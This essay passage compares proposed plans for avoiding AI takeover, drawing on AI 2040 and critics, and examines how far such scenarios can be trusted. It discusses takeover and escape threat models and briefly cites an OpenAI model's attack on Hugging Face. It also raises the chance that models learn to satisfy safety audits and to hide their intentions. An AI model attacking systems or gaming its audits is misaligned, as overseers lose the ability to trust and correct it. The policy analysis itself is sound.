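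## Competing plans and how they compare

A plan that depends on a fragile agreement may still be the best one available. In its introduction to Plan A, Astral Codex Ten suggests treating the plan as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes banning data centres or retraining workers, voters can ask where the proposal would eventually lead and whether that outcome is as good as Plan A's. Supporters of other plans can judge Plan A against their own in the same way.

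### Five plans sorted by political will

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a post that sorted plans for avoiding an AI takeover by how much political will they need. Greenblatt later helped write *AI 2040*, in which an American president chooses among five plans in 2029. Under Plan A, America and China slow down together. Under Plan B, America sabotages its rivals and spends the extra time on safety. Under Plan C, the leading company gives up part of its lead to do more safety work, and under Plan D the companies race. Plan S shuts down the development of more capable AI.

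Eli Lifland estimated how each plan would turn out if someone attempted it from early 2029, and five of the writers estimated how likely each plan was to happen. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports their figures, which treat slowing down through American regulation as a separate plan called C+:

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
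|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: slow down together | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: hold rivals back | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: regulate at home | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: spend the lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland left Plan S out of this comparison. He had little confidence in the exact numbers, but was confident that Plan A was substantially better than B, C or D. All five writers thought Plan D was the most likely path. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo gave Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance, which is a little higher than the range here, perhaps because his estimate also covered similar plans.

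The same figures can justify campaigning for a more modest plan. By Lifland's estimates, moving from Plan D to Plan A would raise the chance of avoiding takeover by 47 percentage points, and moving to Plan C would raise it by 15. By this measure, a campaign for Plan C would do as much expected good as one for Plan A if it were about three times as likely to succeed.

The writers also disagree about how dangerous the weaker plans are. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of takeover under Plan C at roughly 70 per cent, while Greenblatt put it at about 20 per cent. No writer put the chance under Plan A below 19 per cent. These estimates may rest on different assumptions, but anyone who accepts Greenblatt's estimate for Plan C has little reason to prefer Plan A as protection against takeover. The case for Plan A would then depend on its other aims, such as preventing war and stopping a few people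 from controlling the most powerful AI.

Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* sorts plans by strategy rather than by political will, with categories that include dominance, relinquishment and standardization.

### Sabotage

In the Plan B branch of *AI 2040*, the president offers advanced AI to countries that join an American-led coalition and treats the others as adversaries. The government merges the main American projects into one that the president ultimately controls. Other countries ask how they can check that America is following its own rules, but America refuses to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. The rivalry escalates from cyberattacks to physical sabotage. By 2031 the president must choose between handing power to AIs and moving closer to war.

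The writers think a well-executed Plan B might gain more time than Plan C, but they worry that a government would carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown. That would raise the risk of war without giving safety researchers any extra time.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to keep the balance of power. Under its system, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and modelled on nuclear deterrence, any state that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt before it succeeded. Countries that would otherwise lose the race use this threat to make racing ahead pointless, whereas in Plan B the leading country uses sabotage to stay ahead.

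This kind of deterrence needs no treaty, and unlike Plan A, it doesn't require the leading country to put its data centres within a rival's reach. But like Plan A's threat to destroy data centres, it works only if a government recognises the danger in time. Spies could also start a conflict by mistaking an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance. Even successful deterrence leaves the alignment problem unsolved. It might give researchers more time, but governments and companies would still have to use that time well.

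### A short delay or none

In the Plan C branch, the president spends a year talking to companies, China and other governments. Britain, France, India, Australia, Japan and South Korea push for a deal that would let countries like them build advanced AI too. The talks fail because China insists on inspecting American data centres and America won't allow it. The leading American company reluctantly pauses, but its competitors begin to catch up. The companies then tell the president that they can spend 20 per cent of their compute on safety and still move comfortably faster than China. The rest of the story is much like the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

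Plan D gives safety a small share of resources, though at least 1 per cent. The president promises light regulation to encourage innovation and wants to beat China to superintelligence. AI automates coding in early 2030 and becomes superintelligent about a year later. Over the whole period, safety researchers do about 200 person-years of work, compared with a million under Plan A.

Many opponents of a slowdown would reject the premise of this comparison because they don't expect superintelligence soon. They see light regulation as a sensible way to treat a useful technology.

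The plans that AI companies publish mostly concern how to train and test their own models. In 2025 Anthropic described one such plan on its alignment research blog. Researchers audit a model several times during training, using many techniques in parallel. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the approximate cause, rewind part of the training and try again. If attempts keep failing in the same way, they change the plan and try to explain why alignment looks intractable.

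How well this works depends on how often training goes wrong. Suppose nine attempts in ten produce a dangerous model, and the audits catch 90 per cent of these and pass all the safe ones. Out of 100 attempts, ten safe models and nine dangerous ones would pass, so a model that passed would have a 47 per cent chance of being dangerous. If only half the attempts went wrong, the chance would be 9 per cent. Anthropic's researchers would also learn from each failure, which should improve later attempts, unless they were mainly learning how to satisfy the audits.

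*We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares plans by how many conditions each one needs. It counts at least eight for the safety plan Google published in April 2025. If each of eight independent conditions had a 90 per cent chance of holding, there would be a 43 per cent chance that all eight held. An international halt seems to need fewer conditions, but one of them is that rival governments agree to it, which could be harder to meet than all of Google's conditions put together.

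Some people at AI companies want a slowdown that covers everyone. According to Hamamoto, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in late July 2026 asking the American government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. In a second part, published on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said the company would also experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

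Amodei's measures resemble a small version of Plan C, although the AI Futures Project expects the training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only days. A company acting alone can't wait much longer than its lead without falling behind its competitors.

### Shutting development down

In the Plan S branch, a new president says that "what we need is for nobody to build god", and China agrees to a worldwide halt. People keep using existing models. AI research becomes as disreputable among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists. Progress continues, mostly in secret, at less than a tenth of its former speed.

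Nate Soares called *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but he prefers Plan S because he doubts that anything like modern methods can produce a safe superintelligence. His colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty to carry out such a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any new training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would ban new training runs of that size.

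Anyone with more than 16 H100 equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. America and China would lead the council that governs the treaty. If a country outside the treaty tried to build superintelligence, members would first try diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means.

The treaty would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, three years from now 16 chips could do what takes 432 today (16 × 3³). After ten years, 16 chips could do what takes about 945,000 today, and inspectors would have to start considering ordinary computers too.

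Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors could check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Self-driving cars and other specialised uses of AI would remain legal.

Scher and colleagues think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the treaty, because governments already take strict precautions against much smaller risks in industries such as nuclear power. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on Soares's pessimism. They acknowledge that the world would forgo some benefits of AI, that America would give up its technological lead, and that inspections could expose secrets. Governments might also abuse their new powers, but Scher and colleagues consider that less dangerous than letting between one and ten people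 control a superintelligence.

The restrictions would last until alignment researchers had years of success and broadly agreed on methods that work. This could take decades. If a country seemed to be developing superintelligence in secret, other countries' leaders might have to choose between letting it continue and abandoning the treaty to build their own first.

*AI 2040* says Plan S might even be better than Plan A. It cites the plan's simplicity as an advantage, since well-meaning regulators would be less likely to get it wrong, but predicts that the agreement would eventually break down. A reader suggested making the agreement last by destroying advanced chip factories and the machines inside them. One author thought this could plausibly be as good as Plan A or better. A drawback is that 100,000 hidden chips would give their owner more power in a world without advanced AI than under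 Plan A, where everyone else would have advanced AI too.

Another reader wanted to spend the extra decades raising human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to build. The writer thought this was almost impossible to do for the whole population within 30 years. If intelligence rose in only some people, they might race to superintelligence even faster.

### Starting with domestic regulation

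Richard Ngo objects to treating AI mainly as a race between America and China. He expects AI to disrupt politics inside both countries well before superintelligence arrives, which should make their leaders cautious. American Republicans remember censorship on social media and fear that AI will make it worse, while Democrats fear the power of technology billionaires. China's leaders care above all about stability, and AI could help people express their discontent.

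Ngo points out that America never raced against the Soviet Union as hard as a united country could have, because conflicts over civil rights and the Vietnam War divided it. He fears that planning for a race will help cause one by making restraint look naive. He would build any treaty on existing domestic regulation, because leaders could more easily use a deal imposed from above to strengthen their own power.

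Mowshowitz dislikes the race framing too, but says this is how people in Washington already talk. He thinks they would dismiss a scenario that ignored how little America and China trust each other.

Kokotajlo has moved towards Ngo's approach. By late July 2026 he thought America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to 80,000 Hours. In August his team published four tentative options, which Hamamoto summarises. Regulators could temporarily stop companies from improving their most capable models, including those they use only internally. They could let companies automate AI research only with older models, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Outside assessors could enforce a limit on risk. Or the law could require each company to reserve a minimum share of its compute for customers and safety work.

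The last option could have a large effect. The team's example reserves 70 per cent of compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. Kokotajlo has cited estimates that leading companies now spend about half their compute on AI research, so this would cut research compute roughly tenfold. Larsen says the team's best guess is that a tenfold cut would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to 8. A one-year explosion would then take about six years, which is as long as Lifland expects under Plan A. But companies would also have to buy fewer new chips, because a tenfold increase in total compute would cancel the cut.

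Foreign competitors could also make the slowdown pointless. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Kokotajlo's team expects China to slow down as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advanced algorithms to copy. Both could be partly right, since Chinese companies might reach the American level quickly and then find it much harder to go beyond it.

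### Defence, triggers and trial and error

Vitalik Buterin favours preparing for danger without first settling whether superintelligence is near. He popularised d/acc, the defensive approach behind one of the Foresight Institute's two future scenarios. Its defences, such as faster vaccine production and software that is harder to hack, would be useful however AI develops. His proposed triggers for considering a slowdown, such as mass unemployment, would cover cases where those defences weren't enough.

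Scher and colleagues doubt that defenders can always keep up. Biological attacks may remain much cheaper than defending against them. Even if defenders could eventually secure every important computer system, AI might learn to attack those systems before then. Scher and colleagues also want limits in place before anyone trains a dangerous model, because after that governments would have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones. If unemployment were the trigger for those limits, they might come too late.

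Séb Krier objects to one big plan for AI and the economy. He says governments usually draft strategies that keep their options open, whereas a detailed plan fixes too many assumptions in advance. He would rather see competing or distributed institutions than a system that two powerful governments coordinate. He also doubts that superintelligence has to be a single entity with its own drives. If it doesn't, one sudden takeover would be less likely.

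In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project compares its plan with preparations for the Normandy landings. The planners knew events would quickly depart from the plan, but they couldn't have organised the invasion without one. The team also notes that its own scenario contains many AIs with different goals. The Normandy comparison supports planning in general, but the commanders there agreed on their aims, while Krier disputes the aims of Plan A as well as its details.

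Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), look for a position between preparing for superintelligence to transform society and defending things as they are. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will produce superintelligence. They want governments to reform institutions. They also want governments to help society withstand shocks, which they think has been badly neglected.

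These approaches work well when people can recover from their mistakes. If a new AI system causes a financial crash, regulators can change the rules afterward. They wouldn't get that chance if the first serious mistake were a successful AI takeover.

### The plans side by side

When Larsen surveyed the rival plans in July 2026, none had a public scenario nearly as detailed as Plan A, which makes a fair comparison difficult. Plan A specifies where data centres would go, so critics can ask why Canadians would accept Chinese ones. A vaguer plan may have equally awkward problems that nobody has noticed.

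The table summarises the plans as their supporters describe them. The judgements about failure and cost also draw on the objections above.

| Plan | Assumed speed of AI progress | Cooperation needed | Main way of failing | Cost if progress proves slow | Full scenario? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: slow down together | Superintelligence around 2031 without a deal | America and China, then most countries | The agreement collapses after compute has grown | High: inspections and limits with little benefit | Yes |
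| B: hold rivals back | As in Plan A | America's allies | War, or sabotage without a slowdown | High: unnecessary conflict | Short sketch |
| C: spend the lead | As in Plan A | Little | Too little time to solve alignment | Low: a few months' delay | Largely, in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* |
| D: race | Fast in the scenario, though many supporters expect slower progress | None | Loss of control, or one group takes power | Low | Largely, in the race ending of *AI 2027* |
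| S: shut down, including the proposed treaty | Possibly fast, with no reliable warning | Nearly worldwide | A secret project, or collapse of the ban | Very high: decades of lost benefits | Short sketch and a draft treaty |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Fast enough to upset the balance of power | No treaty, but rivals must understand the threat | Misjudgement leads to war, or an attack comes too late | Moderate: continuing tension | No |
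| Domestic regulation first | Fast, but regulation can slow it | None at first | Foreign companies overtake | Moderate: less research at home | No |
| Defence with agreed triggers | Undecided | Agreement on the triggers | Attack outpaces defence, or people ignore the triggers | Low: most defences are useful anyway | Partly, in the Foresight Institute's d/acc future |
| Trial and error | Gradual enough to correct mistakes | Little, except on risks such as biological weapons | A mistake that nobody can undo | Low | No |
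| Institutional resilience | Fast in the laboratory, slower in society | Mostly domestic reform | Institutions adapt too slowly | Low: reforms have other uses | No |
| Companies' repeated testing | Slow enough to test and retrain | None | A dangerous model passes the tests | Low: more testing | No |

The plans with the fewest downsides if AI progress is slow tend to offer the least protection if it is fast. Starting with domestic regulation is a partial exception, because a government can tighten or relax its own rules without a rival's agreement and can still pursue a treaty later.

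### Which disagreements are about facts

Many of these disputes would disappear if people agreed on how fast AI will improve. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found the plan so implausible that he hardly knew where to begin. He described "an epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like him, who don't.

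The difficulty of alignment is another factual question, and even *AI 2040*'s own authors disagree about it. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover in a race range from 10 per cent for Kokotajlo to 55 per cent for Greenblatt. These figures combine their views under looser assumptions than Lifland's. The choice between Plan A and Plan S also depends on how long an agreement would last. A government could test some of these beliefs before committing to a plan, for example by limiting domestic research for six months and watching whether Chinese progress slowed. Testing whether an AI was hiding its intentions would be much harder.

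Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same probabilities. Suppose two people agree that building superintelligence soon carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and that waiting 20 years would reduce the risk to 2 per cent. About 60 million people die each year, so about 1.2 billion would die during the wait. With about 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk by eight percentage points would save 640 million lives on average. Someone who gives no weight to future generations and expects superintelligence to prevent most deaths might go ahead, while someone who cares about future generations as much as about people alive today would wait, because extinction would prevent all future generations from existing.

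Disputes about power involve both facts and values. Krier and the supporters of the treaty disagree about whether governments or AI companies are more likely to abuse advanced AI, and history provides some evidence on that. But evidence can't determine how much freedom researchers should give up to make everyone safer, or whether Americans should accept a stronger China in return for a lower risk of extinction.

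## How far such scenarios can be trusted

Suppose a plan needs ten steps to reach a good outcome, and each step has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Someone who hears the steps one at a time may find each one likely and still be surprised that the whole plan is so unlikely to succeed.

The same arithmetic can make almost any outcome look impossible. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) considers AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. It lists ten steps needed to reach such AI by 2043, rates most of them more likely than not, and multiplies the probabilities. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that the paper counted some difficulties twice. It gives researchers a 60 per cent chance of developing the necessary algorithms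 in time, partly because complicated projects so often go wrong, and a later step lowers the total again in case the algorithms run too slowly.

The number of steps is also up to the author. Splitting an 80 per cent step in two and giving each half 80 per cent cuts its probability to 64 per cent, even though the author has learned nothing new. The probability of a late step is hard to estimate because people tend to picture it happening in today's world. For example, a Chinese government that had already let American inspectors into its data centres would probably be easier to negotiate with than the present one.

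People can also repair failures in a plan. If they repaired half of the failures in the ten-step plan, each step would in effect have a 90 per cent chance of success, and the whole plan about 35 per cent. Marius Hobbhahn, who helped write the six success stories of 2022, at first felt that Plan A needed too many unlikely things to go right. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he then decided that the problem was just very hard and that this was the best plan anyone had.

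### Why detail persuades

Adding a detail to a story can't make it more likely. A treaty signed in 2029 after an AI hacks a power grid is one kind of treaty signed in 2029, so it can't be more probable than a treaty signed that year for whatever reason. It often feels more probable because the hack gives governments a motive to sign.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind as a story the "simulation heuristic". In an experiment that John Carroll published in 1978, some people imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. People then rated a candidate as more likely to win if they had imagined him winning than if they had imagined his opponent winning.

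Professional forecasters make similar mistakes. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension that year. Both groups gave very low estimates, but the average estimate for both events happening was more than three times the average for the suspension alone.

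No analyst contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version. Those who saw the shorter one may not have thought of Poland, in which case their estimates were too low. A detailed scenario can correct that oversight, but people raise their estimate for the future they have just read about and forget to lower their estimates for the others.

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a study of forecasts by 284 experts, describes an exercise in which specialists estimated the chances of various futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and then worked through scenarios of how each might happen. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100 per cent.

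For example, an expert might give the break-up of Canada a 20 per cent chance. The expert then imagines it happening after a referendum, after a recession and after a constitutional crisis, finds each story fairly plausible, and gives each one 15 per cent. These add up to a 45 per cent chance of a break-up, but the expert hasn't lowered the chance that Canada stays together.

The scenario exercises reduced accuracy most among the people who were usually better at forecasting. Tetlock called them foxes, because they drew on many ideas, whereas hedgehogs explained most things with one big idea. Foxes were more willing to take each new story seriously, so they gave too much probability to too many of them. A simple precaution is to estimate the probabilities of all the alternatives at once, including "something else", and make them add up to 100%.

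### Experiments on scenario planning

Scenario planning seems to improve some kinds of judgement. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) had business students give ranges for uncertain quantities before and after working with several scenarios, and their ranges widened. Schoemaker considered this an improvement because people's ranges are usually too narrow. He argued that the method uses one bias to offset another, since vivid stories make unlikely futures feel possible and so counteract overconfidence about the expected one. But a wider range is not always more useful. A forecast that superintelligence will arrive between next year and 2300 has a good chance of being right, but it gives a government almost no information to plan with.

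In *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) report an experiment on framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented as gains instead of losses. Among the 252 graduate management students who took part, those who used scenario planning were less prone to the bias and did better on a measure of decision quality. The task was only an exercise, though, and the students' decisions had no real consequences for them.

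*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2015) reports field experiments in which practitioners judged investments in transport infrastructure. They tended to think better of an investment after seeing a scenario in which it was useful, and worse of it after one in which it wasn't. Using several scenarios didn't generally make them less confident, but it made them favour more flexible investments.

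All three studies measured people's opinions soon after the exercise, and none checked those opinions against later events. The studies also mostly support using several contrasting futures, as the British government does. *AI 2040* has one long scenario in which the recommended plan works, with much shorter branches for rival plans and for failures such as regulators approving a dangerous AI. Its readers therefore spend most of their time reading about the future its authors want. If they respond as the transport experts did, that alone would make the plan look better to them.

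### Track records

Writers who have been right before deserve more trust, but how much depends on what they were right about. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, *What 2026 looks like*, predicted technology well. He expected training costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars and models that think for longer before they answer, and both happened. He also expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already playing at about the level of strong human players in late 2022.

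His political predictions were less consistently accurate. He foresaw a fight over chips more than a year before America's sweeping export controls of October 2022. But the internet hasn't split into four ideological territories, and he has accepted that he overestimated AI's power to persuade people.

Scott Alexander had already joined the team behind *AI 2027* when he published his favourable verdict in Astral Codex Ten, so it isn't independent. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the essay appeared, which is some sign that it impressed people who knew the technology.

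*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it contains more numbers. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress on its quantitative measures at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The team's estimate that summer was 70 to 90 per cent. The story's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, about 23 months after publication. If progress stayed at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, it would arrive after about 35 months, in March 2028. At 90 per cent, it would arrive after about 26 months, around May 2027. So the story's dates were too early, though perhaps by no more than a year.

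In a discussion of the grades, the AI Futures Project said it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. It had published the scenario before the research group METR found that AI tools could slow experienced programmers down. This error matters more than a missed benchmark because the scenario's sudden acceleration in 2027 depends on AI's help with research growing quickly from that starting value.

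The forum post *Checking in on AI-2027* was more favourable. *AI 2027* had predicted that by mid-2025 coding agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. One model scored 80 per cent in August, and another reached 82 per cent at the end of September. The post called this remarkably close. But the team had made the prediction in April, only a few months ahead, so a one-month delay would mean progress was about a fifth slower than predicted.

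A fairer test compares many forecasters on the same questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses one such survey, although the AI Futures Project helped write the analysis. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, ranked second among 413 entries for forecasts of AI in 2025.

Kokotajlo's forecast has also changed. He told the legal affairs site Lawfare that his median date for automated AI research was 2027 when the team began writing *AI 2027* and 2028 when they published it. It moved to 2030 in late 2025 and was back to about 2028 by August 2026. Revising a forecast as evidence comes in is good practice, but a reader who remembers only the title won't know about these revisions.

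In July 2026, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that events were still roughly following *AI 2027*. He was inclined to say that alignment was going worse than he had expected and governance better, the reverse of what he would have said a year or two earlier. The OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face was a worse case of misalignment than anything in the story's version of 2026. But the leading AI company had not captured the Trump administration, as OpenBrain does in the story, and officials were more willing to restrain companies than he had expected.

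Séb Krier complains that people who praise *AI 2027* are selective about its political record and ignore its mistaken theories of how governments work. Even honest readers are likely to be selective, because benchmark scores are much easier to check than theories of presidential behaviour. Most grading therefore covers the technical predictions.

This makes it hard to use the track record to judge Plan A, whose least certain steps are political and extend to 2040. Tetlock found that experts' accuracy on political and economic questions fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people in Washington know what is politically feasible now but are bad at predicting what will be feasible in a few years. He is probably right, but nobody has shown that AI forecasters predict this better.

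### Wishes and expectations

*AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation and its effects as predictions. Richard Ngo thinks the result is really an optimistic forecast, which leaves out undesirable futures as well as implausible ones. Readers can't tell which events the authors want, which they merely expect, and which they dislike but included for realism.

The handover of power to AI in 2040, for example, could be the best outcome the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good outcomes, or the one they thought people would accept most readily. Someone who objects to the date needs to know which, because the objection is to the authors' political judgement if they would prefer 2060, and to their values if they want 2040.

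Ngo also thinks that a scenario can change what people consider possible, so deciding how optimistic to make it is a political choice. If well-known advocates of caution publish a plan with progress as rapid as Plan A's, anyone who wants slower progress may look unreasonable. Opponents could also cite the plan as proof that even cautious people want rapid change.

Krier complains that scenarios mix description, prediction and values in one story, and that so much detail can create "a false sense of coherence." *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* concedes that the team should have separated these better, but doesn't accept that a writer can easily make a scenario favour any outcome. While working on Plan A, the team often found that an attractive idea was inconsistent with another part of the plan and had to choose between them.

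Writing the story out helps make it consistent, but its assumptions can still be wrong. Andy Masley, an early reviewer, was surprised by how hard it was to find holes in the scenario's conclusions once he had accepted its assumptions, but he had no idea whether those assumptions were right. They included extremely rapid progress, very difficult alignment, and AI that can replace most human labour.

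The team wrote a supplement, "Plan A Assumptions", to help readers tell which parts are aspirations and which are realistic. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that readers should treat everything outside the main recommendations as a prediction, but admitted that there were too many grey areas to list. In the story, for example, America extends the Citizen's Dividend to foreigners but pays them less than Americans. The team recommends the dividend and some foreign aid, but the lower rate is its guess about what America would do. In the long run, the team would like equal payments.

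The list helps a careful reader, but it doesn't make clear how to treat ten years of good decisions by the American government. If those decisions are part of the recommendation, the plan requires much more than a treaty. If they are predictions, they are very optimistic. Kokotajlo said the team hadn't wanted to recommend that governments obey it forever, which suggests they are predictions. But on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described American wisdom as an assumption of the story.

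Authors can also fail to list an assumption they haven't noticed making. A reader of the launch post for *AI 2040* pointed out that most politicians treat AI and China as separate issues, whereas both presidential candidates in the scenario connect them. The reader also wondered why no candidate proposes that the government take over the AI companies. Voters dislike the companies, the government has the legal power, and a takeover is easier to explain in a campaign than a treaty with shared inspections. It might also be a more natural response if the government considers AI as dangerous as the scenario describes.

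### The odds attached to Plan A

The people who wrote Plan A have published several probabilities for it. They don't all measure the same thing:

| Estimate | Whose | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 5–20% | The team | Plan A, or something like it, happens |
| 3–15% | Five of the writers | Plan A happens |
| 15%, later 18% | Kokotajlo | Plan A happens |
| About 15% | Kokotajlo | Total catastrophe, if Plan A happens |
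| 28% | Lifland | AI takeover, if a government attempts Plan A from early 2029 |
| About 48% | The plan's designers | The agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years |

The 5–20 per cent estimate has to cover a whole family of slowdown agreements, because the team says that events will obviously never match the scenario exactly. Most of these agreements would lack particular details of the story, such as Mongolia's involvement. The estimate also doesn't measure how good the plan is. Doctors can recommend that a patient stop smoking even if they expect to be ignored, and Kokotajlo defends recommending Plan A on much the same grounds. The odds also depend partly on what people do with the plan, since a campaign for the agreement could raise them.

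Kokotajlo has already changed his own estimates. In August 2026, Kevin Frazier of Lawfare said in an interview with him that Kokotajlo had raised Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent after the Hugging Face attack and cut Plan D, an unrestrained race, from 30 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo didn't dispute the figures. Plan A gained only three of the ten points Plan D lost, and the other seven went to other courses, such as a slowdown without China.

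The 15 per cent chance of catastrophe is conditional on Plan A happening. Kokotajlo is much more pessimistic overall. He told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't expect people to solve the main problems in time, and that under present conditions AIs would more likely than not turn against humans. Combining the July estimates gives a 4 to 17 per cent chance that something like Plan A happens and avoids catastrophe. This excludes the chance that some of the other plans turn out well, so it is not humanity's total chance of survival.

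A plan can avoid catastrophe and still fail to reach a good future. By Lifland's estimates, Plan A's chance of a great future is 30 percentage points lower than its chance of avoiding AI takeover. The gap includes outcomes in which humans keep control of AI but a dictator takes power.

The estimates are also hard to reconcile. Total catastrophe should include an AI takeover, yet Kokotajlo's 15 per cent is below the writers' lowest estimate for a takeover under Plan A, 19 per cent. He may have been imagining a plan that governments had carried out successfully, while the others included failed attempts. Or he may have been speaking loosely in a long interview.

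Even if every catastrophe followed a collapse of the agreement, a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 48 per cent chance of collapse would mean that fewer than a third of collapses end in catastrophe (0.15 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 0.31). Lifland, by comparison, gave an ordinary race a 75 per cent chance of ending in takeover. These figures are consistent only if many collapses are mild, or if a race after a failed agreement is much safer than an ordinary race. Kokotajlo expects such a race to be somewhat safer, because researchers would have had several more years to study AI. Critics who worry about the extra compute expect it to be more dangerous.

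None of these numbers is based on similar cases, because there haven't been any, so the difference between 15 and 18 per cent is not a measurement. The numbers are useful for comparing the authors' beliefs and for finding inconsistencies like the ones above.

### Questions to ask of a plan

A reader can test a plan without assigning a probability to every step, by changing or removing one step at a time to see which steps the plan depends on. Plan A, for example, would work in much the same way if the Citizen's Dividend were half as large, but there would be no agreement if neither country could check what the other was doing.

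Plan A's writers disagree about how much the plan depends on total research transparency. On Lawfare, Kokotajlo called it "in some sense, the foundation of the deal", and he has also said that it is probably the part least likely to happen. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough, and one of the plan's writers said in the discussion of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that total transparency was not "load bearing". Anyone who agrees with Kokotajlo on both points should be considerably more pessimistic about Plan A than someone who agrees with his colleagues.

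The team's role-plays provide a little evidence. By July 2026 it had run about 100, and around ten of them began with America and China already interested in a deal like Plan A. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that those games ended better on average. But in a recent one, the players limited the compute used for AI development without being able to see how people were using it. They kept tightening the limit, so few researchers could work with advanced AI and alignment hardly improved. Then a new administration lifted the restrictions, companies rushed to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. He thought this kind of failure had happened about twice. Ten games are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but these failures suggest that limiting compute isn't enough if nobody uses the extra time well.

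The plan's reliability also depends on what happens when an important step fails. The team's biggest fear is that regulators will approve a dangerous AI, and Kokotajlo thinks this is most likely in the early years, when regulators have the least experience. If that AI escapes human control, nothing later in the plan can repair the mistake. His next concern is that the agreement will break down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan that has nothing to do with AI. He expects this to leave the world no worse off than having no deal, provided the two countries destroy the data centres they built while it lasted. Readers who doubt that they would do so have reason to consider a breakdown much more dangerous than he does.

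Authors should be able to say what would make them change their plan. Kokotajlo would lean towards a complete shutdown if he became convinced that agreements could stay stable for decades. He would want something faster if a ten-year slowdown turned out to require trusting China not to take over the world. He uses the Battle of Midway to warn against ignoring a failed test. In a Japanese war game before the battle, the officer playing the Americans placed their fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. By Kokotajlo's account, the planners dismissed the result on the grounds that the Americans didn't know the Japanese were coming. The Americans did know, and they attacked much as the officer had.

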